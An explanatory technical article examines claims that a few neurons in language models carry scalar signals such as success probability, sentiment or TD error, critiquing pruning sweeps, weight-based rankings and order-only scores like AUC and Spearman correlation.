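# Finding the few neurons that carry a scalar signal in a language model: pruning sweeps, rank correlation and their limits

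## What does it mean for a few neurons to carry a number?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, often search the activations for a single quantity, such as how likely the model is to answer correctly or how favourable a review is. Some also report that a few neurons carry the quantity. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) reported this for a model's chance of success in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They trained a small predictor on the activations and found that it predicted about as well after they discarded up to 99% of its inputs. They named the remaining inputs "value neurons".

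"Carry" is a loose word. It covers several claims, and good evidence for one of them can be no evidence at all for another.

### Hidden states, neurons and probes

Current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass every token through a stack of layers. For each token the model holds a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden state, also known as the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. After layer $i$ the hidden state is therefore

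$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention block's output and $m^{(i)}$ the MLP's. One entry of this vector is a coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, worked with a small model that has 1,280 of them, so 1% would be about 13.

MLP neurons are inside the feed-forward block, which expands the hidden state into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and projects the result back down to length $d$. Each entry of the longer vector, just after the nonlinear function, is an MLP neuron. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) count roughly 12,000 in a model with 70 million parameters and 524,000 in one with 6.9 billion. They use the word "neuron" only for these units, while Xu and colleagues use it for a coordinate of the hidden state.

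The nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, which makes meaningful quantities more likely to line up with single neurons. The neurons are therefore called a privileged basis. Nothing in the basic design singles out the coordinates of the hidden state in the same way. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by looking for the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates from the MLP's output, a vector that has the same length as the hidden state and also lacks a privileged basis. With a better method for ranking components, about 200 MLP neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

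A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on the activations of a model whose own weights stay fixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) traces the method to neuroscience, where researchers used linear decoders to study what populations of brain cells represent. A probe can be as simple as a weighted sum, but Xu and colleagues used a two-layer network with 1,024 internal units that takes one layer's full hidden state as input and outputs one number.

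That number is the scalar signal. In the value-neuron work it is the state value. Write $s_t$ for the text so far, and let $r(s_T)$ be 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if not. Then

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(s_T) \mid s_t\,],$$

the probability that continuing from here will end in a correct answer. If a model restarted many times from the middle of a calculation and finished correctly in 70% of the runs, the state value at that point would be about 0.7.

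Uncertainty, another scalar signal, is how widely the model's probabilities spread over the possible next tokens. It can differ from state value, since a model may be sure of its next word while heading toward a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues tried to predict success from the probability of the most likely first token. Across four models and two benchmarks, the average AUC was 0.48. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Sentiment, the third example, runs from negative to positive and describes the text more than the model's chance of success.

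### Five claims

Suppose someone proposes a small set of neurons for one of these numbers. Any of the following might be meant.

1. The number is decodable from the activations. A probe with access to all of them predicts it on new data. This establishes that the information is present somewhere, in a form the probe can extract.
2. The small set suffices to decode it. A probe restricted to the set does about as well as the full probe. This adds a location where enough of the information lies, and leaves open how many other locations would serve.
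3. The set is the only one, or the best one. This adds a comparison with everything outside the set. For "best", other sets of the same size must predict less well. For "only", the remaining neurons must fail once the set is gone.
4. The model uses the set. The claims above concern what an outside observer can compute from the activations. This one concerns what the model's own later layers compute from them: overwrite the set, and the output should change in the way a change in the number would lead one to expect.
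5. The set is the mechanism of a behaviour. This adds an explanation. The behaviour normally comes about through these neurons, by a route that someone can trace, and not through parallel routes that happen to run alongside. Researchers have made claims of this strength about "knowledge neurons" and individual facts.

The list runs roughly from weak claims to strong ones, but a claim can hold without the one before it. For example, a model could use a set of neurons that has a dozen equally good substitutes.

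### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early case shows that one of these claims can hold without another. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte of text. The network was an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and updates a running state, here of 4,096 units. A simple classifier using all 4,096 units labelled 92.88% of a set of IMDB film reviews correctly, and a threshold on just one unit labelled 92.30% correctly.

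So sentiment could be decoded, and one unit was enough to decode it nearly as well as all 4,096. The gap of 0.58 points doesn't show that almost everything the model retained about sentiment sat in that unit, because the gap would be just as small if the other 4,095 units held a second copy. Radford and colleagues nevertheless took it to suggest this, and OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), described the unit as containing "almost all of the sentiment signal".

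They did hold something close to one. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, retrained the classifier with the sentiment neuron left out of its inputs. The accuracies, in per cent, on four collections of reviews were:

| Classifier's inputs | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
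| All but the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Dropping the unit never lowers accuracy by as much as one point, and on the Stanford data it raises accuracy slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. The comparison is uneven because each classifier had 100 units, and it is still remarkable that one unit in 4,096 does so well. But they also found other single units that rivalled it, which is more direct evidence against calling it the only one.

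Radford and colleagues had better evidence on a separate question, whether the model uses the unit. When they held the unit at +1 or −1 during text generation, the model wrote positive or negative reviews accordingly, although the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences. Donnelly and Roegiest's re-test doesn't contradict this, because they removed the unit only from a classifier's inputs, never from the running model. The sentiment neuron may well influence the model's text and still be replaceable as a classifier input. Neither experiment traces how the network computes the unit's value, or shows that the unit determines the tone of reviews the model writes when its value isn't held fixed.

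The name given to the number may also be wrong. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test example, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. To a large extent, this classifier had learned to decode the sentiment of the last few words.

### Sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues brought the search to transformers and made it systematic. For over 100 features in seven models, they restricted a linear probe to at most $k$ MLP neurons and lowered $k$ from 256 to 1, a procedure similar to the pruning sweep in the value-neuron work. Their features were yes-or-no properties of the text, such as whether it is in French, though the method extends to continuous numbers.

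Some features can be detected from a single neuron. One neuron is active on French text, and another is active on the word "return" only in Go code. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's prediction error on French by 8% on average and left other text nearly unaffected. In the largest model, zeroing a single neuron of this kind raised the error by 0.2%. A neuron can therefore detect a feature very well even when the model barely depends on it.

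Other features had no dedicated neuron. Many neurons that seemed to detect only a particular phrase, such as "social security", were also active on many unrelated phrases in a wider sample of text. But the sum of three of these neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

### Superposition

The usual explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition: a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, if it gives them directions that are not quite at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to understand completely. The network compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$, then tries to recover the list as

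$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training penalises errors on important features more heavily.

When the network has two dimensions for five features and every feature is always active, it gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs that point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because when one is active, its neighbours also appear weakly active. Rare features are seldom active together, so the interference does little harm.

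A direction in a model's hidden state $h$ is a list of weights $w$, one per coordinate, and the amount of a feature present is the weighted sum $w \cdot h$. A direction can coincide with one coordinate, but most do not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah note that if a model places a feature in a random direction, each of the $d$ coordinates receives about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the feature's magnitude. With 1,280 coordinates, that is under 3% each, so the signal is spread across all the coordinates even though it is one-dimensional.

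A probe that keeps 13 of those coordinates keeps about 1% of the signal's squared size. Whether it can still recover the number depends on how much else varies in those 13. If little else does, the probe will recover the number even when the signal is thoroughly spread out, and almost any 13 coordinates would suffice.

Sentiment lined up with a single unit in an LSTM, whose internal gates act on each unit separately and so give it a privileged basis, much like that of MLP neurons. In transformers, according to *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, a single direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment signal, and interventions confirm that this direction affects the output.

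### Does theory predict value neurons?

Xu and colleagues offer an argument for expecting state value to sit in few coordinates. They call it motivation, not proof, and it has two steps. Let $R$ be 1 if the model will end up correct, and let $h$ be the hidden state. Bayes' rule, written in log-odds, gives

$$\log\frac{P(R=1 \mid h)}{P(R=0 \mid h)} = T(h) + c, \qquad T(h) = \log p(h \mid R=1) - \log p(h \mid R=0),$$

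where $c$ is the log-odds of success before anyone looks at $h$, and so the same for every hidden state. Everything in the hidden state that bears on success therefore comes down to $T(h)$, the log-likelihood ratio, which is a single number. A small number of neurons could in principle hold it.

They could, but the formula gives no reason to think they do, because $T$ is a function of the whole vector. Suppose the hidden states that precede correct answers form a round cloud centred on a point $\mu$, those that precede wrong answers form an identical cloud centred on $-\mu$, and each cloud has variance 1 in every direction. The ratio then works out as

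$$T(h) = 2\,\mu \cdot h = 2\sum_i \mu_i h_i.$$

One coordinate is enough to compute $T$ if $\mu$ lies along one axis, while every coordinate counts equally if the entries of $\mu$ are all the same size. Rotating the axes turns one case into the other and leaves $T$ unchanged for every state, so we can't infer how many coordinates are needed to compute $T$ from the fact that it is a single number. The algebra also holds if $R$ is any other yes-or-no label instead of correctness, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters.

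The second step appeals to superposition. The argument is that features that are frequent and important during training tend to get dedicated representations, so an estimate of success, which is useful at every stage of reasoning, should get one. Part of this is reasonable. In the toy models, important, frequently active features do get their own dimension. Gurnee and colleagues add that continuous quantities tolerate interference worse than yes-or-no ones, and state value is continuous and always present. If a model tracks state value at all, it is a fair guess that it does so along a clean direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, likewise says only that frequent features may require "cleaner directions".

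A feature can have a direction to itself without that direction lining up with a single coordinate. In the toy model that gives features dimensions of their own, one can rotate $h$ freely and adjust the weights to match without changing what the network computes, so a feature's dedicated dimension can point anywhere. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found neurons dedicated to single features only when they applied a ReLU to $h$ itself, which privileged its axes. They give the transformer's residual stream as an example of a representation without privileged axes, and the value neurons are in the residual stream.

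Real hidden states do not fit this picture exactly. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah confirmed that rotating a trained transformer's hidden state leaves its performance practically unchanged, once the normalisation step is slightly simplified. Yet in their models, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values, which would not happen along random directions. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each weight, so that the updates depend on the choice of axes. Training may therefore align some signals with coordinates. This explanation would not be specific to expected success, and its most visible effect is on coordinates with very large activations.

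## How is a pruning sweep carried out?

Xu and colleagues base their claim about value neurons on a pruning sweep, in which they scored the same probe repeatedly while giving it fewer and fewer of its inputs. The pruning ratio, $p$, is the share of inputs removed. A score that barely drops as $p$ approaches 1 counts as evidence that a small set of neurons carries the signal.

### The procedure

1. Run the language model on many questions. Store its hidden state after a chosen layer, and record the outcome, such as whether the finished answer was correct.
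2. Set some questions aside for testing. Train a probe on the rest, with all $d$ coordinates as inputs.
3. Give each input an importance score and rank the inputs by it.
4. Choose a pruning ratio $p$ and remove the $pd$ lowest-ranked inputs.
5. Score what is left of the probe on the questions set aside, without retraining it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at higher ratios, and plot the score against $p$.

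The ranking happens only once, so the surviving sets are nested. Any coordinate that survives at $p = 0.99$ also survives at $p = 0.9$. Ranking once also keeps the compute low, since each further point on the curve takes one more evaluation and no training.

Pruning leaves the language model unchanged, so the model keeps its full hidden state and gives the same answers as before. The size of the selected set depends partly on where the researcher chooses to stop. Stopping at $p = 0.99$ leaves 1% of the neurons and stopping at $p = 0.9$ leaves 10%, even if the curve is flat throughout.

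### The value probe

Most of the models in the study are versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that other researchers had trained further with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Xu and colleagues had each model answer benchmark questions and gave every answer a mark $r$, which was 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. State value is a probability that no single answer reveals, but a probe can still learn it from single answers because the prediction $v$ that minimises the average squared error $\mathbb{E}[(r - v)^2]$ is the mean of $r$. If the model succeeds on 70% of the questions that the probe cannot distinguish, the best prediction for all of them is 0.7.

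One could train the probe only on pairs of a question and its outcome. Xu and colleagues instead used temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method from reinforcement learning that also draws on the hidden states in the middle of each answer. For an answer that ends at step $T$, the TD error at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} r(s_T) - V(s_T) & \text{if } t = T,\\ \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

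and training minimises the expected sum of squared errors, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \delta_t^2\right]$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1. When it equals 1, the quantity the probe should learn is the plain probability of success.

Suppose the probe predicts 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4 at three successive points, and the answer is wrong. With $\gamma = 1$, the errors are 0.1, −0.3 and −0.4, and the loss is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.26. Training moves the last prediction toward the outcome and each earlier prediction toward the one after it, so information about the outcome gradually spreads back to the start of the answer. One answer supplies many training steps, though they all depend on a single outcome.

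The probe itself computes

$$V(h) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{1024} u_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(c_j + \sum_{i=1}^{d} W_{ji}\,h_i\Big),$$

where $h_i$ is the $i$-th coordinate of the hidden state, $W_{ji}$ is the weight from that coordinate to hidden unit $j$, and $u_j$ is the weight from that unit to the output. Xu and colleagues kept the network small on purpose, so that its predictions would reflect information already in the hidden state and not features the probe had learned for itself.

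The probe is much smaller than a language model but still large relative to its own training data. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists a hidden size of 3,584 for Qwen-2.5-7B, which gives the probe's first layer about 3.7 million weights. Xu and colleagues trained on 80% of each dataset and kept 20% for validation. For MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, they trained on 400 and validated on 100. A probe of this size could memorise 400 outcomes, so only its score on the other 100 is evidence that it generalises.

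The main sweeps test the probe at $s_0$, when the model has read the question but hasn't yet written anything. The score is the AUC of the predicted value $V(s_0)$ against the eventual outcome. It therefore measures how well the probe predicts the outcome before the answer begins, although the probe learns from whole answers.

To rank the inputs, they added up the absolute weights leaving each one:

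$$I_i = \sum_{j=1}^{1024} |W_{ji}|.$$

This sum is the L1 norm of the input's weights. Pruning removes the inputs with the smallest $I_i$ from the inner sum of the probe and leaves all other weights unchanged.

The formula for $I_i$ leaves out the output weights $u_j$, so an input can rank near the top without affecting the prediction. This happens, for example, when an input has large weights into two hidden units that always respond alike, and the output layer adds one unit and subtracts the other, so that their contributions cancel. A high rank means that the first layer of the probe gives the input a lot of weight. Such an input usually influences the prediction, but not always.

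### From ratios to counts

Pruning ratios are easier to judge as numbers of coordinates. *Black-Box Inference* also lists a hidden size of 1,536 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the two models would keep roughly these many inputs per layer:

| Pruning ratio | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,536 | 3,584 |
| 0.50 | 768 | 1,792 |
| 0.80 | 307 | 717 |
| 0.90 | 154 | 358 |
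| 0.96 | 61 | 143 |
| 0.98 | 31 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 15 | 36 |

Xu and colleagues used 15 pruning ratios, from 0 to 0.99. They describe the probe as relying on "less than 1%" of the neurons, but at the highest ratio it still keeps 1% of them, or about 36 in the 7B model, so "about 1%" would be more accurate. The sweep didn't test smaller numbers of neurons, such as 20, 5 or one, so the curves can't show where prediction would break down.

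The 36 coordinates also belong to one layer. The 7B model has 28 layers, so a set of that size in each would total about 1,000 coordinates.

The curve's shape depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. If $p$ runs evenly from 0 to 1, the step from 0.98 to 0.99 takes up a hundredth of the width, although it halves the number of inputs kept. Even a steep fall there would look like a small hook at the right-hand edge. A logarithmic axis for the number of inputs kept would give every halving the same width.

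### The curves

The main example comes from layers 2 to 4 of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Xu and colleagues find that as $p$ rises, AUC does not decline significantly, and at first it increases slightly. They report similar curves for the same model on a third mathematics benchmark, Minerva Math, and on two sets that include science questions, ARC and the STEM part of MMLU.

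Changing the model made little difference. The curves were also nearly flat for the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen on GSM8K, and for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on MATH500. The AUC stayed about level or rose in layers 5, 6, 10, 14, 22 and 28 of the 1.5B model, which has 28 layers.

Agreement across model families and datasets is stronger evidence than agreement between neighbouring layers. Each layer only adds an update to the same coordinates, so if a few of them are enough to predict success after layer 3, they will probably still be useful after layer 4. The flat curves at layers 2, 3 and 4 are therefore only partly independent results.

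The most likely explanation for the slight increase is that the full probe had overfitted, since pruning cannot add information to the probe's inputs. The full probe had learned weights for thousands of coordinates from a limited number of outcomes, and some of those weights fitted chance patterns in the training questions. Deleting them improved the ranking of new questions. If so, the score at $p = 0$ is an easy standard to match, because a probe with better-chosen weights might have got more out of the full hidden state. Matching that score would not show that the pruned probe captures everything the full hidden state contains about the signal.

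A flat curve can also have a low AUC throughout. Before the answer begins, the AUCs are moderate, and Xu and colleagues call the signal at this point relatively weak. In one test they trained a value probe on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to GSM8K, where its AUC was 0.692.

The scores are higher at the last token of the finished response. Xu and colleagues ran this version of the sweep on Minerva Math with four models (Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen), and the AUC stayed mostly above 0.8 over a wide range of pruning ratios. They take this as confirmation that value neurons encode reward at both the start and the end of generation.

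The probe's task differs between the two positions, though. At $s_0$ it predicts the outcome of an attempt that hasn't started. By the last token, the hidden state can reflect the whole solution, including any contradiction, abandoned calculation or missing final answer, so a probe could detect a bad solution even if the model had kept no running estimate of success. The high AUCs at the last token are therefore good evidence that a small set of coordinates is enough to judge a finished solution, but they add little evidence that the model forms an expectation in advance.

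### Keeping or retraining the weights

Xu and colleagues leave the surviving weights unchanged during the sweep, whereas Gurnee and colleagues retrain the probe every time they change the number of neurons. They retrain it partly because choosing the best set directly is so hard. There are about $10^{86}$ ways to pick 36 coordinates out of 3,584, too many to try. For small sets, Gurnee and colleagues first filtered out the less promising neurons, then used an optimisation algorithm that can provably find the best set among the rest. For larger sets, they used a method called adaptive thresholding, in which they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, trained a new probe on those, and continued with smaller and smaller sets.

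Retraining the probe matters when neurons duplicate each other. If ten neurons carry nearly the same signal and a probe spreads its weight evenly over them, each gets a modest weight. A ranking made once at the start may then place all ten low, causing the whole group to be pruned. Under adaptive thresholding, the retrained probe can shift weight onto the remaining copies, and one of them may end up ranked first.

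Fixed weights can also fail because the constants $c_j$ inside the hidden units suit the full set of inputs. Suppose a coordinate stays near 40 for every question and has a weight of 0.1 into some unit. Removing the coordinate lowers the unit's input by about 4 on every question, and the ReLU may then output zero for all of them, even though the coordinate carried no information about success. A purely linear probe would not have this problem with AUC, since lowering every prediction by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. In the two-layer probe, a researcher could avoid much of this problem by replacing each pruned coordinate with its average instead of deleting it.

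A fall in a fixed-weight curve may mean that the surviving coordinates lack the information, or that they hold it in a form the old weights can't use. A flat curve is easier to interpret. Xu and colleagues' design is stricter than one that refits the weights, and the surviving coordinates still predicted success.

Retraining a classifier on the neurons that are kept can help a great deal, even if those neurons were picked at random. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained new classifiers to recognise parts of speech from small groups of neurons in BERT, an older language model. Thirty random neurons gave an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for thirty picked by the best ranking method. With a hundred neurons, the figures were 0.92 and 0.98. The results of a sweep with retraining therefore mean little without a curve for random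 sets of the same sizes.

### Penalties during training

The ranking also depends on how the probe was encouraged to distribute its weights. Many researchers add a penalty on large weights to the training loss. For a linear probe with weights $\theta_i$, the common choices are

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i |\theta_i| \quad \text{(L1, or lasso)}, \qquad \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2 \quad \text{(L2, or ridge)},$$

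or the sum of both, which is known as the elastic net. In each case the researcher can then rank neurons by the absolute size of their weights. An L1 penalty in training is a separate matter from the L1 norm that Xu and colleagues use for ranking. Their training loss, as given above, contains no L1 penalty.

An L1 penalty pushes the weights of less useful inputs to exactly zero. If it zeroes 90% of the weights, pruning the corresponding inputs changes nothing, so the curve has to be flat up to $p = 0.9$. The flat stretch shows only that the penalty made the probe sparse. Judging how good the sparse probe is requires comparing its score with that of a probe trained without the penalty.

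An L2 penalty makes weights small without making them zero, and it tends to spread weight across coordinates that carry the same information. If two identical coordinates need a combined weight of 1, the L2 penalty is lowest when each gets 0.5. The L1 penalty is the same for every split between them, so an L1 probe may keep either one arbitrarily. With a hundred identical coordinates, L2 would give each a weight of 0.01, and all hundred could rank below a single unrelated coordinate with a weight of 0.02. A signal can therefore look unimportant because the model stores it many times. Xu and colleagues trained with AdamW, a version of the Adam algorithm that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, which has an effect similar to an L2 penalty.

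Fan and colleagues tested how much the ranking rule matters in practice for BERT. They compared the top neurons from six ranking methods by intersection over union (IoU), the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number in either. On average, the L1 method's sets had an IoU of 0.240 with those of the other methods, and the L2 method's sets had 0.177. Random sets scored 0.021. For two sets of 50 neurons, an IoU of 0.24 means about 19 in common. The methods clearly detect something real, but most of the neurons on one method's list are missing from another's.

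### Weight alone or weight times activation

The probe multiplies each coordinate's activation by a weight, so the weight alone doesn't determine how much the coordinate contributes. Suppose coordinate A has a weight of 0.1 and its activation varies across questions with a standard deviation of 50, while coordinate B has a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A typically moves the sum inside the probe by $0.1 \times 50 = 5$, and B by $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Ranking by weight removes A first, although A has ten times the effect.

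Rescaling a coordinate can change the ranking without changing any of the probe's predictions. If we divide coordinate A by 50 and multiply its weight by 50 to compensate, its weight becomes 5 and it ranks above B. Ranking by weight therefore reflects both how much the probe depends on a coordinate and the scale on which the model stores it. These scales differ widely in hidden states, most of all for the outlier coordinates, whose activations are far larger than the rest.

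Researchers who shrink language models by deleting individual weights have met the same difficulty. The traditional method, magnitude pruning, deletes the smallest weights. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a two-input example much like the one above to show where this goes wrong, and proposes a method called Wanda, for "weights and activations". Wanda multiplies each weight's magnitude by the norm of its input, measured over a sample of data. As *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) sets out, the two methods choose the set $S$ of deleted weights to minimise different sums:

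$$\text{magnitude: } \sum_{(i,j)\in S} w_{ij}^2, \qquad \text{Wanda: } \sum_{(i,j)\in S} w_{ij}^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2],$$

where $x_j$ is the input that the weight $w_{ij}$ multiplies. In the example, Wanda's cost of deleting A's weight is 25 and that of deleting B's is 0.25, if both coordinates average zero.

A short derivation in *STADE* (2025) shows where such a score comes from. Take a linear layer with constant term $B$, delete the weight $W_j$ on an input with mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$, and allow the constant to change to $B^*$. The expected squared change in the output is

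$$(B + \mu_j W_j - B^*)^2 + \sigma_j^2 W_j^2.$$

If the constant is unchanged, with $B^* = B$, the two terms add up to $W_j^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$, which is Wanda's criterion. If the constant can absorb the input's average contribution, with $B^* = B + \mu_j W_j$, the sum falls to $\sigma_j^2 W_j^2$. The two criteria agree for inputs that average zero, but differ greatly for a coordinate that is large and nearly constant. The variance version better measures how much information a coordinate carries, because a constant value can't distinguish one question from another.

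Both formulas estimate the damage from deleting one input at a time. If two inputs are correlated, deleting both can do much more or much less damage than deleting each one separately would in total, depending on whether their contributions add up or cancel. A sweep that deletes thousands of inputs at once can have this problem with any ranking that scores inputs individually.

The simplest way to make a value probe's weights comparable would be to standardise each coordinate across the training questions before training, so that every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying $I_i$ by the coordinate's standard deviation after training would serve a similar purpose. Xu and colleagues describe feeding the hidden state directly into the value probe. They do standardise activations over the tokens of each response when they analyse TD errors, but that procedure cannot be applied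 at $s_0$, where no response exists yet.

Leaving the coordinates at their original scales can bias the ranking for or against those with a large spread, and the direction of the bias has to be measured for each probe. A coordinate with a large spread can make its full contribution with a small weight, and AdamW's weight decay favours small weights, which would push such coordinates down the ranking. But the gradient for a weight grows with the size of its input, which would push them up. AdamW evens out much of this difference in gradients by rescaling its updates, though perhaps not all of it.

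A coordinate can contribute a lot to the probe's output without helping it predict the outcome. Coordinate A might move the prediction by 5 for reasons unrelated to success, and then removing it would improve the AUC. Ranking coordinates by weight times spread finds those that best preserve the full probe's output, including its mistakes. To find the coordinates that best predict the outcome, a researcher has to compare sets of coordinates by their score on held-out questions, as Gurnee and colleagues do.

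Despite these problems with the ranking, an AUC that stays flat up to $p = 0.99$ shows that the 36 remaining coordinates are enough for the probe, because a poor ranking can't make uninformative coordinates predict success on new questions. But the ranking rule determines which 36 coordinates are called "value neurons", and a rule that accounted for their spread might have picked different ones.

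## What does a flat rank-correlation curve show?

A pruning sweep usually plots a score that depends only on the order of the predictions. For the value neurons, this score is AUC. Xu and colleagues also describe a second group, the "dopamine neurons", which they score by Spearman correlation, the correlation between two lists of ranks. Neither score depends on the size of a prediction, so a curve can stay flat while pruning badly distorts the number the neurons are said to carry.

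### Scores that depend only on order

To compute a Spearman correlation, replace each value by its rank within its own list, then take the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks. If neither list contains ties, this reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks in pair $i$. The result is 1 if the lists have the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

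Suppose a probe predicts the TD error, the change in state value from one reasoning step to the next, for five steps:

| True TD error | Rank | Prediction | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1 | −0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.4 | 2 | −0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 0.0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$.

Dividing every prediction by ten doesn't change their ranks, so the rank correlation stays at 0.8. But the mean squared error rises from 0.27 to 0.38, hardly better than the 0.40 from predicting zero every time.

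As $p$ rises, the predictions may shrink toward a constant, because the sweep removes inputs but leaves the weights unchanged. The rank correlation won't change as long as the predictions stay in the same order.

AUC has the same property. If the probe predicts $v_1, \dots, v_{n_1}$ for the successes and $u_1, \dots, u_{n_0}$ for the failures, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[v_i > u_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i = u_j]\Big),$$

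where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Take three successes with predictions of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failures with 0.6 and 0.3. The success has the higher prediction in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. It would also be 0.83 if the predictions were 0.509, 0.507, 0.504, 0.506 and 0.503, although the probe would then be putting every question at practically even odds.

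Correct order is enough for tasks such as picking the best of four candidate steps, but not for a rule like "use more computing time on any question with less than a 20% chance of success". To show that the predicted values stay accurate after pruning, a researcher would also have to plot a measure that depends on their size, such as the mean squared error. For state value, another option is to check calibration, for example whether the model succeeds on about 70% of the questions for which the probe predicts 0.7.

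### The search for dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues use the name "dopamine neurons" for hidden-state coordinates that predict TD errors. They describe the name as an analogy of computational role, not a biological correspondence. Dopamine neurons in the brain become more active when an experience exceeds expectations and fall silent when it disappoints (Mesa 2026, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*). The standard account, which Mesa notes has come under scrutiny in recent years, is that these cells signal a reward prediction error, the equivalent of the TD error in reinforcement learning.

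In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, they looked for these coordinates in surprising answers. A surprising success was a correct answer for which the value probe had initially predicted a low chance of success, and a surprising failure was the reverse. They standardised and smoothed each coordinate's activation along the answer, then took its maximum in every surprising success and its minimum in every surprising failure. A coordinate's "dopamine score" was the median of the maxima minus the median of the minima. They selected the 50 coordinates with the highest scores in each layer as the dopamine neurons.

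The main example was coordinate 1,517 in layer 5. In one surprising success, the coordinate peaked when the model found a critical logical step and again when the model derived the final result. It dipped in one surprising failure, where the reasoning went wrong.

This selection rule is weak. A standardised activation averages zero, so nearly every coordinate that fluctuates has a high above zero and a low below it, and therefore a positive score. The score also ignores timing, so a coordinate with occasional sharp spikes in both directions would rank high even if the spikes were unrelated to progress. The illustrations show the timing, but only for a few chosen answers.

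The later version replaces this rule with a measurement of the TD errors themselves and a pruning sweep. Xu and colleagues divide each answer into paragraphs and write $s_t$ for the text up to the end of paragraph $t$. From each boundary, the model completes the answer $K$ separate times, and the share of correct completions is the estimate $\hat V(s_t)$. At the end of the answer, the estimate is simply the mark, 1 or 0. The TD error of paragraph $t$ is then

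$$\delta_t = \gamma \hat V(s_t) - \hat V(s_{t-1}),$$

with $\gamma = 0.99999$, which is practically 1. If 3 of 10 completions succeed before a paragraph and 8 of 10 succeed after it, the paragraph has a TD error of 0.5.

Each of the probe's inputs is a coordinate standardised over the tokens of the response, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then averaged over the tokens of a paragraph. The inputs therefore describe how the paragraph differs from the rest of the response. Because the mean and standard deviation cover the whole response, the inputs for an early paragraph depend slightly on later text.

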